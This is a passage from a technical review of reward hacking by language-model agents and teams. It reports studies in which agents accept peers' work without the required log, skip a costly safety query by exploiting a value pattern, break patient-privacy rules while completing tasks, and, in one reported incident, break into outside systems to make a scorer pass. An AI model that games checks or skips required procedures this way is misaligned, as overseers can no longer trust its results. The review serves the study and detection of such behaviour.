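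$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) applies the same argument to difference rewards over whole episodes. On average, training with them changes the agents' policies in the same direction as training with the shared reward, and under technical conditions it converges to a local optimum of that reward. If the reward function is unknown, a network can learn to predict the reward, and its predictions can be used to compute the subtracted baseline. Errors in the network do no systematic harm because they affect only that baseline.

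The result also limits how far counterfactual credit can correct a wrong reward. In the method of Castellini and colleagues, the first term is the reward the team actually received. If a faulty judge supplies that reward, the judge's errors pass in full into the average update. In the example of the two robots at the door, with the additive reward and holding as the default action, each robot earns a difference reward of 10 for carrying, whatever the other does, so both still learn to carry. Less noise also speeds up learning, so a team should reach a judge's weak points sooner.

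Park attributes his result to counterfactual credit tying each agent's reward to its real marginal effect, but that effect is on the judge's score, not on the tests. If an agent adds a confident summary that impresses the judge, resampling its contribution removes the summary, and the agent gets credit for the whole difference in score. The comparison does cancel any bonus the judge gives for the other agents' style, but that bonus gave the agent no reason to change its own behaviour.

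### Possible reasons for the small gap

The theory thus predicts no lasting advantage for counterfactual credit under a faulty judge, so the small gap needs another explanation. The team trained with counterfactual credit may have optimised the judge's score less. Its final score from the judge was 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the team trained with the shared reward. Over the second half of training, its pass rate on the new tasks stayed at 0.60 while the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.03, so its score from the judge must have fallen from about 0.70. If the training rule had succeeded in raising the score, the score would probably not have fallen, even on new tasks. As on a Goodhart curve, a team that optimises the proxy less may keep more of the true reward.

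The way the experiment applies the credit could explain the weak optimisation. In COMA, the counterfactual difference replaces the advantage. In Park's description, it multiplies the advantage, so the product is positive when both are negative. Suppose four attempts score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and that resampling one agent's contribution would give 0.7 each time. The table shows how strongly training reinforces the agent's text under each rule.

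| Attempt | Advantage | Shared reward × advantage | Counterfactual credit alone | Counterfactual credit × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each that scored 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The one that scored 0.4 | −1.73 | −0.69 | −0.30 | 0.52 |

Training with the shared reward correctly discourages the bad attempt, and counterfactual credit alone would too. But multiplying that credit by the advantage reinforces the bad attempt nine times as strongly as each good one. If the resampled score equals the group's mean, the product is $(r - \bar r)^2/\sigma$, which is never negative and is largest for the attempts that score furthest above or below the mean. When most scores are high and a few are very low, this rule pushes the team towards lower scores.

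The argument that baselines cancel out no longer applies either. The advantage depends on the agent's own action, so the subtracted score affects the average update when it is multiplied by the advantage. The credits are also small. A contribution that shifts the score by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1, whereas the shared reward would give it about 0.7. Optimisers that rescale their steps would undo a uniform reduction, but they would not correct a reversed sign.

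This explanation assumes that the code follows the formula as written. It also doesn't explain why the team improved by 13 percentage points on the training tasks, which scrambled updates should not have produced. The high pass rate on new tasks is less puzzling. It may be close to the team's pass rate before training, and its lead of 0.10 over the shared-reward team has a standard error of about 0.07.

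A few further runs could settle the matter. One would replace the advantage with the counterfactual credit, as in COMA. Another would measure the shared-reward team's gap earlier in training, when its judge score was also 0.63. If the gap was just as small then, counterfactual credit protects only by slowing optimisation, and stopping early would achieve the same without three extra judge evaluations per attempt. Testing the untrained team would show whether any of the rules improved the code.

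### A fixed reward model and an updated one

The judge in Park's experiment was fixed throughout training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed reward model can affect a single language model learning mathematics. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and is given the correct answer along with each attempt, so it has far better information than a judge without access to the tests. On a mathematics benchmark, it correctly classified solutions as right or wrong in 89.4 per cent of cases.

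Training went well for about 120 steps. Then the reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, while accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems fell from 58 per cent to below 52. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent in the final evaluation. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of problems for two starting models.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
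| None (untrained) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Both models reached the maximum proxy reward, but their true reward fell well below its level before training. This is a much clearer case of reward hacking than the team experiment.

In the last row, Hong and colleagues update the reward model at every training step. Their method, also called Cooper, relies on a checker that compares final answers by fixed rules. The checker accepts only 63 per cent of correct answers, missing many in unusual formats, but 96 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. The method picks one accepted answer from the model's latest attempts. A helper model then rewrites it to end in a wrong result, and the checker confirms the error. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered version, with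 the same kind of formula used in preference learning. With these updates, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

The updates hardly changed the reward model's benchmark accuracy, which stayed around 89.7 per cent. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy therefore led to opposite outcomes, and the benchmark results did not predict the collapse. It is less clear why the updates work. Hong and colleagues argue that the updates close each loophole as the policy changes. But the wrong answers in the training pairs are altered versions of correct ones, so the reward model is never trained on an actual exploit labelled as wrong. Perhaps repeatedly changing the reward model is enough to stop the policy from settling on one exploit.

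The method beats the checker alone by only half a percentage point in both columns. For tasks with such a checker, designers could use the checker alone as the reward and lose little. The method also needs the checker and a correct answer for every problem, so it cannot help when nobody can verify any of the work.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Without a checker, designers can ask people for new comparisons of what the model now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process with a single policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model picked the better ones in place of people. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on the small model's scores. Most of the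 small models had 70 million parameters, so here too a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point. It did not collapse in later rounds, and the gap between the small model's scores and the true scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant Wolf and colleagues used.

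Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the newest ones, or a fixed-size sample, gave lower true scores at moderate distances from the starting policy. The old comparisons still hold information about behaviour the policy no longer shows but could return to, but keeping them makes each round of reward-model training longer than the last. Averaging several reward models instead helped little with the smallest models and more with models of 160 million parameters.

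The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy, trained afresh on the improved reward. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had over-optimised, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model does not by itself undo behaviour that a policy learned from a worse one, so the designers have to discard the policy as well.

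Both studies have a source of truth outside the loop, either the checker or the large reward model, but a judge that retrains on its own verdicts does not. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

### What remains untested for teams

Mu and colleagues updated a team's reward during training in the particle worlds, but it is an open question whether this would help teams of language models. Cooper and the four-round study each trained a single policy, while Park's judge and the MAPoRL verifier stayed fixed during training.

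A team would make retraining harder in at least two ways. New comparisons would have to cover whole discussions, including ones where only one agent has changed. Designers would also have to choose which policies to reset. If they reset only the agent that wrote the faulty code, its teammates might keep the habits that the old judge scored highly, and the new agent would train alongside them. Resetting every agent avoids this, but it discards whatever they have learned about working together, which was the source of MAPoRL's gains.

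It is also unknown whether a team finds a judge's weak points faster than a single model does. A fair comparison would give both the same judge and the same total training, and compare their pass rates at equal scores from the judge. Park's single agent and shared-reward team differ by 0.17 in the judge's score, so his figures don't provide that comparison.

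## Language-model teams that earn the score without following the intended procedure

Park's judge gave high scores to programs that did not work. A team can also miss its designers' goal when the score is always right about results, if the designers cared about how the team got them. In two studies from 2026, the score measures outcomes correctly, and the agents raise it by skipping a safety procedure. A program computes both scores from known correct answers, so neither is a learned reward, but a reward model that predicted outcomes perfectly would create the same incentives. In the first study, the agents change their behaviour through their own notes, before any training. In the second, they learn to skip the procedure when an optimiser rewrites their prompts, though the study also trains the weights of some models.

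### Two agents that check each other's work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced earlier the same year. Two language-model agents play ten episodes. In each one, they solve separate tasks, such as analysing code, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of its peer's tool calls. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule permits only rejection.

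After each episode, both agents receive the same score, with 10 points for every verdict that matches the true quality of the work. If a peer's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it unseen earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues later trained, solves about 87 per cent of its tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. This difference of 7.4 points is the same whatever the other agent does, so one agent can exploit the score without the other's help, as with the car parked on the ramp. The studies call it collusion when both agents accept without the log, but the agents don't have to agree to do this.

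The agents are told to maximise their total reward while complying with the rule, and they comply in the first episode. They then learn that their rejections were wrong, because the peer's work was usually correct. Each agent writes a private note about the episode and keeps it in memory. After such feedback, 78 per cent of the untrained model's notes relax the rule, for example by treating a matching answer as enough evidence. By the third episode, more than half of the agents have accepted work without the log, and by the sixth, all of them have. Over the ten episodes, both agents accept in 65.0 per cent of cases.

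Agents gain more from accepting work they have not seen when they are better at their tasks, but skill alone does not predict how often they do this. On the same tasks, Gemma 4 31B solved 86 per cent, and both agents accepted unseen work in 14 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 82 per cent, and both agents accepted unseen work in 56 per cent.

Luo and colleagues relate the game to an incident in July 2026, when supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation jointly broke into Hugging Face's systems. An investigation by the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents were trying to make the scorer pass unsolvable tasks.

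### Why a penalty for bad approvals is hard to set

Designers could keep the outcome score and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, wrongly rejecting good work earns −1, and accepting faulty work earns $-(1+\lambda)$. For an agent without the log, the expected rewards are

$$\text{accept} = p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject} = (1-p) - p.$$

Rejecting is better only if $(1-p)(2+\lambda) > 2p$, which means

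$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

| Share of peers' work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow without limit as the agents improve. Designers would also need to know $p$, which differs between tasks and changes during training. With a penalty of 196, rare mistakes would dominate the training signal.

A penalty for breaking the rule itself does not have to grow in this way, but it may not stop agents that already have the habit of breaking it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents play a version of the game until both had accepted without the log in two episodes. He then saved their memories and continued the game, now deducting 10 points each time an agent accepted without the log. Under this scoring, accepting without the log never earns more than rejecting. Both agents still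 did so in 66 per cent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 98 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One possible reason is that both verdicts now earn 0 when the peer's work is correct, so the agents rarely see any advantage in rejecting. An explicit message about the violation reduced the rate to 19 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 per cent for DeepSeek and 86 per cent for Gemini.

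These experiments also give evidence on whether resetting one member of a team is enough. The habit is stored in the agents' memory, not their weights, so Cahyono could reset an agent by wiping its memory. With the original score still in place, GPT-6-Luna pairs returned to mutual acceptance within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one agent kept its memory, and in 2 of 15 when neither did. For Gemini pairs, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to it, even when both agents' memories were wiped.

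Removing the obstacle worked much better. Once Cahyono told the agents that they could send complete logs, they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. That may not hold everywhere, since the untrained Qwen agents still accepted work without the complete log in 47.5 per cent of verdicts in a version of the game that allowed them to send it.

### A reward for verified evidence

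Luo and colleagues train the agents with a different reward, which depends on whether the log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

A program counts the log as received if at least 99 per cent of its 50-character pieces appear word for word in the peer's messages. Without the log, rejecting scores 1 point more than accepting, however often peers are right. A correct verdict with the log scores more than a rejection without it, so the agents also have a reason to send and request logs. Only the weight updates use the new reward, while the agents still see the old score during training and still read that their rejections were wrong.

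An interaction contains hundreds of model calls but only two verdicts per episode, so the algorithm has to assign rewards to the individual calls that led to each verdict. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts in that episode, and a private note gets the reward of its author's next verdict. A call that works on the agent's own task gets 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each call with the same call in other attempts at the same tasks, instead of comparing whole interactions.

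An invented example shows why this matters. In four attempts, an agent gives its verdicts in two successive episodes without having received a log.

| Attempt | First verdict | Second verdict | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | accept | −1 |
| 2 | reject | accept | −1 |
| 3 | accept | accept | −2 |
| 4 | accept | reject | −1 |

The average total is −1.25. If the algorithm compared totals, it would reinforce everything in attempts 1, 2 and 4, including an acceptance in each. Comparing verdict with verdict instead discourages every acceptance and reinforces every rejection. The verdicts must still differ, because if all four attempts accept at the same point, none is better than average and the algorithm learns nothing from that verdict.

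Each agent uses the same weights to solve tasks and to review them, so training only the reviewing can make it worse at solving. The reward for the agent's own task prevents this. After four updates without this reward, the agents solved 80.8 per cent of their tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent with it and 85.8 per cent before training. They also accepted each other's work without the log more often, in 25.0 per cent of episodes instead of 8.3 per cent.

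### Fewer blind approvals without blanket rejection

The full training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues tested the trained agents on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. An agent that rejected everything would do well when no log can arrive, so they also tested the agents with a channel large enough for the logs. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Before | After |
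|---|---|---|
| *Logs cannot arrive* | | |
| Episodes in which both accept | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accept | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| *Logs can arrive* | | |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 47.5 | 33.0 |
| Verdicts that accept correct work with the log | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| Acceptance rate once the log has arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The agents did not start rejecting everything. More than a third of the remaining acceptances counted as having no log are also less serious than they look, because they followed a complete log in a slightly different text format, which the strict check misses.

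Over both settings together, the share of faulty work that the agents rejected rose from 25.0 to 70.4 per cent, but most of this gain comes from the setting in which they reject almost everything. The gain was smaller when logs could arrive, where the published percentages imply that the agents went from rejecting 8 of 26 faulty pieces to rejecting 13 of 28. The reward depends on whether a log arrived and whether the verdict was right, not on how carefully the agent read the log. If 87 per cent of work is correct, an agent that accepts every log unread still earns 0.74 on average.

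The new behaviour does not depend on having a trained partner. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0 per cent. The behaviour also held with a reworded rule and in episodes seven to ten, beyond the length of the training interactions. Trained agents were criticised for rejecting more than untrained ones were, because they rejected more often, but only 32 per cent of their notes after such criticism relaxed the rule. Even then, they accepted in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent before training.

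Luo and colleagues trained one model in one environment. Their method needs a rule that says exactly what evidence a decision requires and a check that the agents cannot tamper with. A rule such as "Approve the code only after the tests pass" would qualify, but a rule whose evidence takes judgement to assess would not.

### Paying to protect a teammate

In the second study, agents can follow the procedure, but they give something up by doing so. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) takes the idea of moral hazard in teams from the economist Bengt Holmström, who studied teams whose members make too little effort because each bears the burden of their own effort but shares the benefit. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two agents has a case with four options. Every option has a visible value, and one is unsafe. Only the agent's teammate can find out which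 one.

Suppose the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe. The second agent can pay to learn this fact and post a warning. The first agent then picks the option worth 8, the best safe one. Paying costs 0.10 and also means giving up an easy question of the agent's own, worth 0.35. The team's score is

$$R = 0.35L + 0.15F + 0.50T - 0.10Q,$$

where $L$ is the share of agents that answered their own question correctly, $F$ the share that chose the best safe option, and $Q$ the share that paid. $T$ is 1 if both chose the best safe option and 0 otherwise.

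| What both agents do | Team succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, warn each other, choose the best safe option | yes | 0.55 |
| Answer their own questions, choose the highest value | no | 0.35 |
| Answer their own questions, choose the second-highest value | yes | 1.00 |

The last row works because the highest-valued option in the original version of the task is always the unsafe one. This pattern isn't in the instructions, but an optimiser can learn it from many episodes and their scores.

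Even if the agents never discover the regularity, they may not follow the procedure. In a simplified analysis that excludes the shortcut, Malenfant gives each agent its own costs and rewards plus the full 0.50 for team success. If both agents pay, each gets 0.55, and if neither pays, each gets 0.35. An agent that pays alone gets −0.10, while its teammate gets 0.50. Paying is worthwhile only if the teammate pays more than 90 per cent of the time. Both agents paying and neither paying are equilibria, as in the stag hunt, so a team could also fail through poor coordination.

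### What the optimised prompts learned

Malenfant optimised prompts with GEPA, in which a language model reviews records of its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents that paid fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. Some of the rise came from better formatting, since only 44.4 per cent of outputs were valid before optimisation and all were valid afterwards. All three optimisation runs produced the same rule of treating the highest-valued option as unsafe and choosing the next one.

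He then froze the prompts and changed the regularity. In the balanced version, an option's value does not predict whether it is unsafe. In the reversed version, the lowest-valued option is unsafe. In both versions, warnings are as accurate as before. The table gives team success in per cent.

| Prompt | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, not optimised | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
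| Muse, optimised | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, optimised, always pays | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, optimised, almost never pays (two prompts) | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |

In the reversed version, the highest-valued option is safe and correct, but the optimised Muse agents always avoid it and choose the second-highest. They never choose an unsafe option, so counting only unsafe choices would miss that they fail every time. Agents without the learned rule can succeed in this version by choosing the highest value, so the unoptimised model's 100 per cent does not show that its queries helped.

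The three Opus prompts came from the same model and optimiser, and all reached 100 per cent success on the original task, so the success rate does not show that only one of them follows the procedure. The two that skip it score higher, at 1.00 against 0.55. Not every model takes the shortcut. With optimised prompts, OLMo3.1-32B reached 91.1 per cent success and paid in 98.4 per cent of cases, whereas Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.1 per cent and never paid.

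### Replaying episodes with and without the query

Malenfant proposes a method called CREDIT to preserve the procedure. CREDIT also rewrites prompts, but trains them on episodes in which the shortcut cannot always work. For each training episode, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents. For each of the two agents, the unsafe option is either the highest-valued or the second-highest, and the four versions cover every combination. No rule based on the visible values alone is right in all four.

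The method then replays each version with and without a query, a comparison related to the counterfactual credit in Park's experiment. If both agents query and succeed, the score is 0.55. If one of them answers its own question instead, its teammate gets no warning, and the score is 0.20 if the teammate chooses wrongly or 0.775 if it guesses right. The query therefore raises the score by 0.35 in the first case and lowers it by 0.225 in the second.

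Optimisation has four stages. The first favours querying, because the worst case is 0.55 with a query and 0.20 without one. The next two train the agents to pass on the warning and to use it. The last runs everything together and adds a bonus only for queries that raise the score in all four versions.

With CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus always paid and always succeeded in the original, balanced and reversed versions. Both models' prompts changed only in the first stage. The strict bonus in the last stage had little effect, since Opus earned it in none of the 32 validation episodes and Muse in at most six. Smaller models learned to pay but did not learn the rest of the task. OLMo-7B paid in 99 per cent of cases, but its teams succeeded only 42 to 54 per cent of the time.

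CREDIT can also preserve useless queries. In the reversed version, Opus paid for a query every time, although no query improved the score in the replays. The training episodes also already break the link between value and danger that the later test changes, so the results don't show whether the method would prevent a shortcut its designer had not foreseen.

### When a cheaper route is an improvement

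A designer could reasonably prefer the shortcut, because on the original task the team succeeds just as often, saves the cost of the queries and has time for its other work. If success is all the designer wants, the optimised Muse team has improved and has not hacked anything. The designer can decide by doing what the experiment did, changing the regularity and checking whether the team still succeeds. The Opus prompt that always pays passes this test, and the prompts that rely on the value of the options fail it. How much the failure matters depends on whether the regularity could change once the team is at work. The test covers only the regularities that someone thinks of changing.

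The peer-checking game allows a similar test. Peers are usually right, so accepting their work unseen is usually correct, and the test uses the cases where they are wrong. When no log could arrive, the untrained Qwen agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work, so their approval saved effort but gave little protection against mistakes.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which a single agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a perfect outcome score, and found at least one broken rule in 48 of them. Some procedures matter less than others. One of the most common violations was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time, which does not necessarily affect the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applied a broader standard that also covers how well the agent served the user. About 27 per cent of GPT-5's successes failed to meet it, as did more than three quarters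 of a Mistral model's.

Other procedures matter even if success never depends on them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients. They achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those. Most often they acted without a necessary permission, and the rule they broke most protects the patient's privacy. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases but broke a rule in 36 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Changing a regularity in the task would not reveal this kind of failure, because an agent could share a patient's records without permission and still reach the right outcome every time.

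## How to detect that a team has departed from what was wanted

Designers can examine the reward before training the team, score part of the team's work independently during training, and compare the trained team's behaviour with behaviour they trust. The early checks take few resources when they need no trained team. But nobody yet knows what the team will do, so the designers have to guess where the reward might be wrong.

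### Comparing reward functions with EPIC

Two reward functions can differ at every step and still lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. These terms cancel along a trajectory, like the $h_i$ terms in MA-AIRL. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores both kinds of difference.

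EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and a random action. For a team, every action here is a joint action. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen mixture of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

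$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. It depends strongly on the coverage distribution, as the example of the two robots at the spring-loaded door shows. Their game has a single state, so converting a reward to canonical form only subtracts a constant. The table compares the true reward with the additive learned one.

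| Coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| The three recorded pairs, equally often | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, but both carry once in a thousand | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| All four pairs, equally often | −0.43 | 0.84 |

In every row, a team that trains on the learned reward ends up with both robots carrying and a regret of 20.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

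$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ has to be large enough that $K$ times each transition's share of the coverage distribution is at least its frequency, at any time step, under the best policy for either reward. Robots that always carry do so with frequency 1, so the second row requires $K = 1{,}000$, and no value of $K$ works in the first. With uniform coverage, $K$ never exceeds the number of joint actions times the square of the number of states. For five agents with six actions each and only ten states, this limit is 777,600.

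EPIC also requires the true reward, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that designers without it can still compare rewards from several learning methods and group similar ones, since a larger group is more likely to be right. But every additive reward fitted to the robots' record would fall into the same group.

Another problem is that the canonical form combines states and actions at random, including combinations that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means querying a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few of the possible transitions have been sampled.

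### Checking joint actions that demonstrators avoided

Designers who have no true reward can still check the learned reward for behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. With five agents and six actions each, 25 joint actions differ from a demonstrated one in one agent's choice, and another 250 in two agents' choices. The designers can sort these 275 by learned reward and show people only those that rank above the demonstrated action. In the door example, the learned reward is 20 when both agents carry and 10 for the demonstrated behaviour, so both carrying would be at the top of the list.

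Changing one agent's choice at a time does not always reveal a faulty reward. In the stag hunt, the spurious reward of 100 for two hares appears only when both hunters change their choice. The check also works on single steps, so it can miss failures that build up over many steps. A car standing on the ramp for one second is normal, and only a longer recording shows that it never leaves.

### Training a team on each candidate reward

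A more direct test is to train a team on the reward and see how well the team does the task. Gleave and colleagues, who call this the rollout method, point out that a good reward can fail the test if the learning algorithm doesn't optimise it, and a bad reward can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. For example, suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

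Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, build this test into the design of the reward. A language model writes programs that give each of two Overcooked cooks extra rewards $r_i$ for intermediate progress. Automatic checks reject programs that crash or produce unbounded values. For each valid program, a new team trains from scratch on

$$\tilde r_i = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda r_i,$$

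where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 20 for every soup delivered and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The method ranks the programs by the task reward alone, so a program gains nothing by being generous. It has two generations of four programs each, and the results of the first generation guide the writing of the second. The table shows the task return of the best team in each generation and of a baseline that trains on the task reward only.

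| Kitchen | Baseline | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains are largest where the cooks depend on each other most. In Forced Coordination they have to hand ingredients across a counter, and in Coordination Ring they block each other in a circular corridor. Invalid deliveries in Coordination Ring also fell from 11.3 per episode to 0.85. The published baseline of 0.15 valid deliveries for that layout is probably a misprint, since a return of 13 at 20 points per soup implies 0.65.

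The comparison somewhat favours the new rewards because it sets the best of several programs against a single baseline. If eight equally good programs differed only by chance, the best would score on average 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. Luck probably does not explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain part of the smaller gains. Urgun and Gungor report the variation between test episodes but not between training runs. Retraining the winning program with new random seeds would show whether its gains were due to luck.

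The study also does not show that the selection caught any reward hacking, because it does not report how the rejected teams scored on their own rewards. Each candidate gets only 21 training iterations, so the selection could accept a reward that a team would exploit after longer training. Designers without a measure like Overcooked's task return would have to ask people to score the finished teams.

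### Tracking the over-reward gap during training

People can also score a small random sample of the team's work while training continues, which gives an estimate of the over-reward gap. To detect an average gap of $\delta$ when the gap varies between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the designers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent episodes. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, which is plausible when the true result is pass or fail, a gap of 0.1 requires $(2.8 \times 5)^2 = 196$ episodes.

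| Gap to detect | Episodes to score |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 784 |

Fifty episodes, the number of new tasks in Park's evaluation, would reliably reveal only a gap of about 0.2 in a single training run.

A generous judge produces a gap before any training, so an increase in the gap is better evidence of hacking than the gap itself. Detecting a rise of 0.1 between two independent samples takes about 392 episodes per sample. Using the same tasks both times can reduce this number, while repeated testing raises it because each test may give a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Lowering the level to 0.25 per cent per test reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, and each test for a gap of 0.1, rather than a rise, then takes about 373 episodes.

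Random samples often miss rare failures. If none of 196 episodes contains a certain exploit, it could still occur in up to 1.5 per cent of the team's work. The gap is also zero if the proxy scores outcomes correctly but the team skips a required procedure, as the agents that checked each other's work did. To detect this, the people who score the sample would have to score the procedure too.

The independent score can also come from automated checks. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), single agents solve programming problems in an environment where cheating is easy, for example by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code. The paper compares three ways to detect this: hidden tests that the agents never see, a language-model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Hidden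 tests mattered more in Park's experiment, where only they revealed the judge's errors, because a judge that looks for cheating can detect a hard-coded answer but not a subtle bug in an honest program.

### Stress tests for evaluators

An evaluator stress test changes a piece of work in a known way and checks whether the score responds correctly. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates edits that preserve the meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and edits that alter the meaning, which should change it. *RubricRobustness* tests model graders by damaging answers they have already scored, either by reversing statements, removing parts, or adding irrelevant text.

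For a team of programmers, the designers could delete a confident summary from the discussion without changing the code, then restore the summary and add a bug to the code. If the score falls after the first change but not after the second, training will reward summaries. Padding tests are meant to find weaknesses like those exploited in the MAPoRL experiment, such as a reward for meaningless text of the required length. The tests should use the team's latest work, because training can produce text unlike anything tested at the start. Even so, they only find weaknesses that someone has thought to test for.

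Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report detection rates for a different approach, which monitors single agents' training episodes. It combines six detectors for signs such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other tasks, and found hacking in 21.3 per cent of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of hacked episodes that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

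| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 78.4% | 81.7% | 0.80 |
| Without the ratio of proxy to true reward | 72.1% | 79.8% | 0.76 |
| Without the correlation of proxy and true reward | 73.4% | 78.5% | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder trained on normal episodes | 72.4% | 67.1% | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 70.1% | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| One-class support vector machine | 68.7% | 62.3% | 0.65 |

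The last three rows are general methods for finding unusual data. Two of the six detectors use the true reward, and removing either of them does more harm than removing any of the other four. Designers who could read the true reward in every episode could train on it directly, so the combined figures overstate how well detection would work for a team with only a learned reward.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. At these rates, the detectors would raise about 174 correct alarms and 48 false ones in 1,000 episodes if 213 were hacked, but about 16 correct alarms and 60 false ones if only 20 were hacked. Shihab and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to evade the detectors.

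### Disagreement among evaluators

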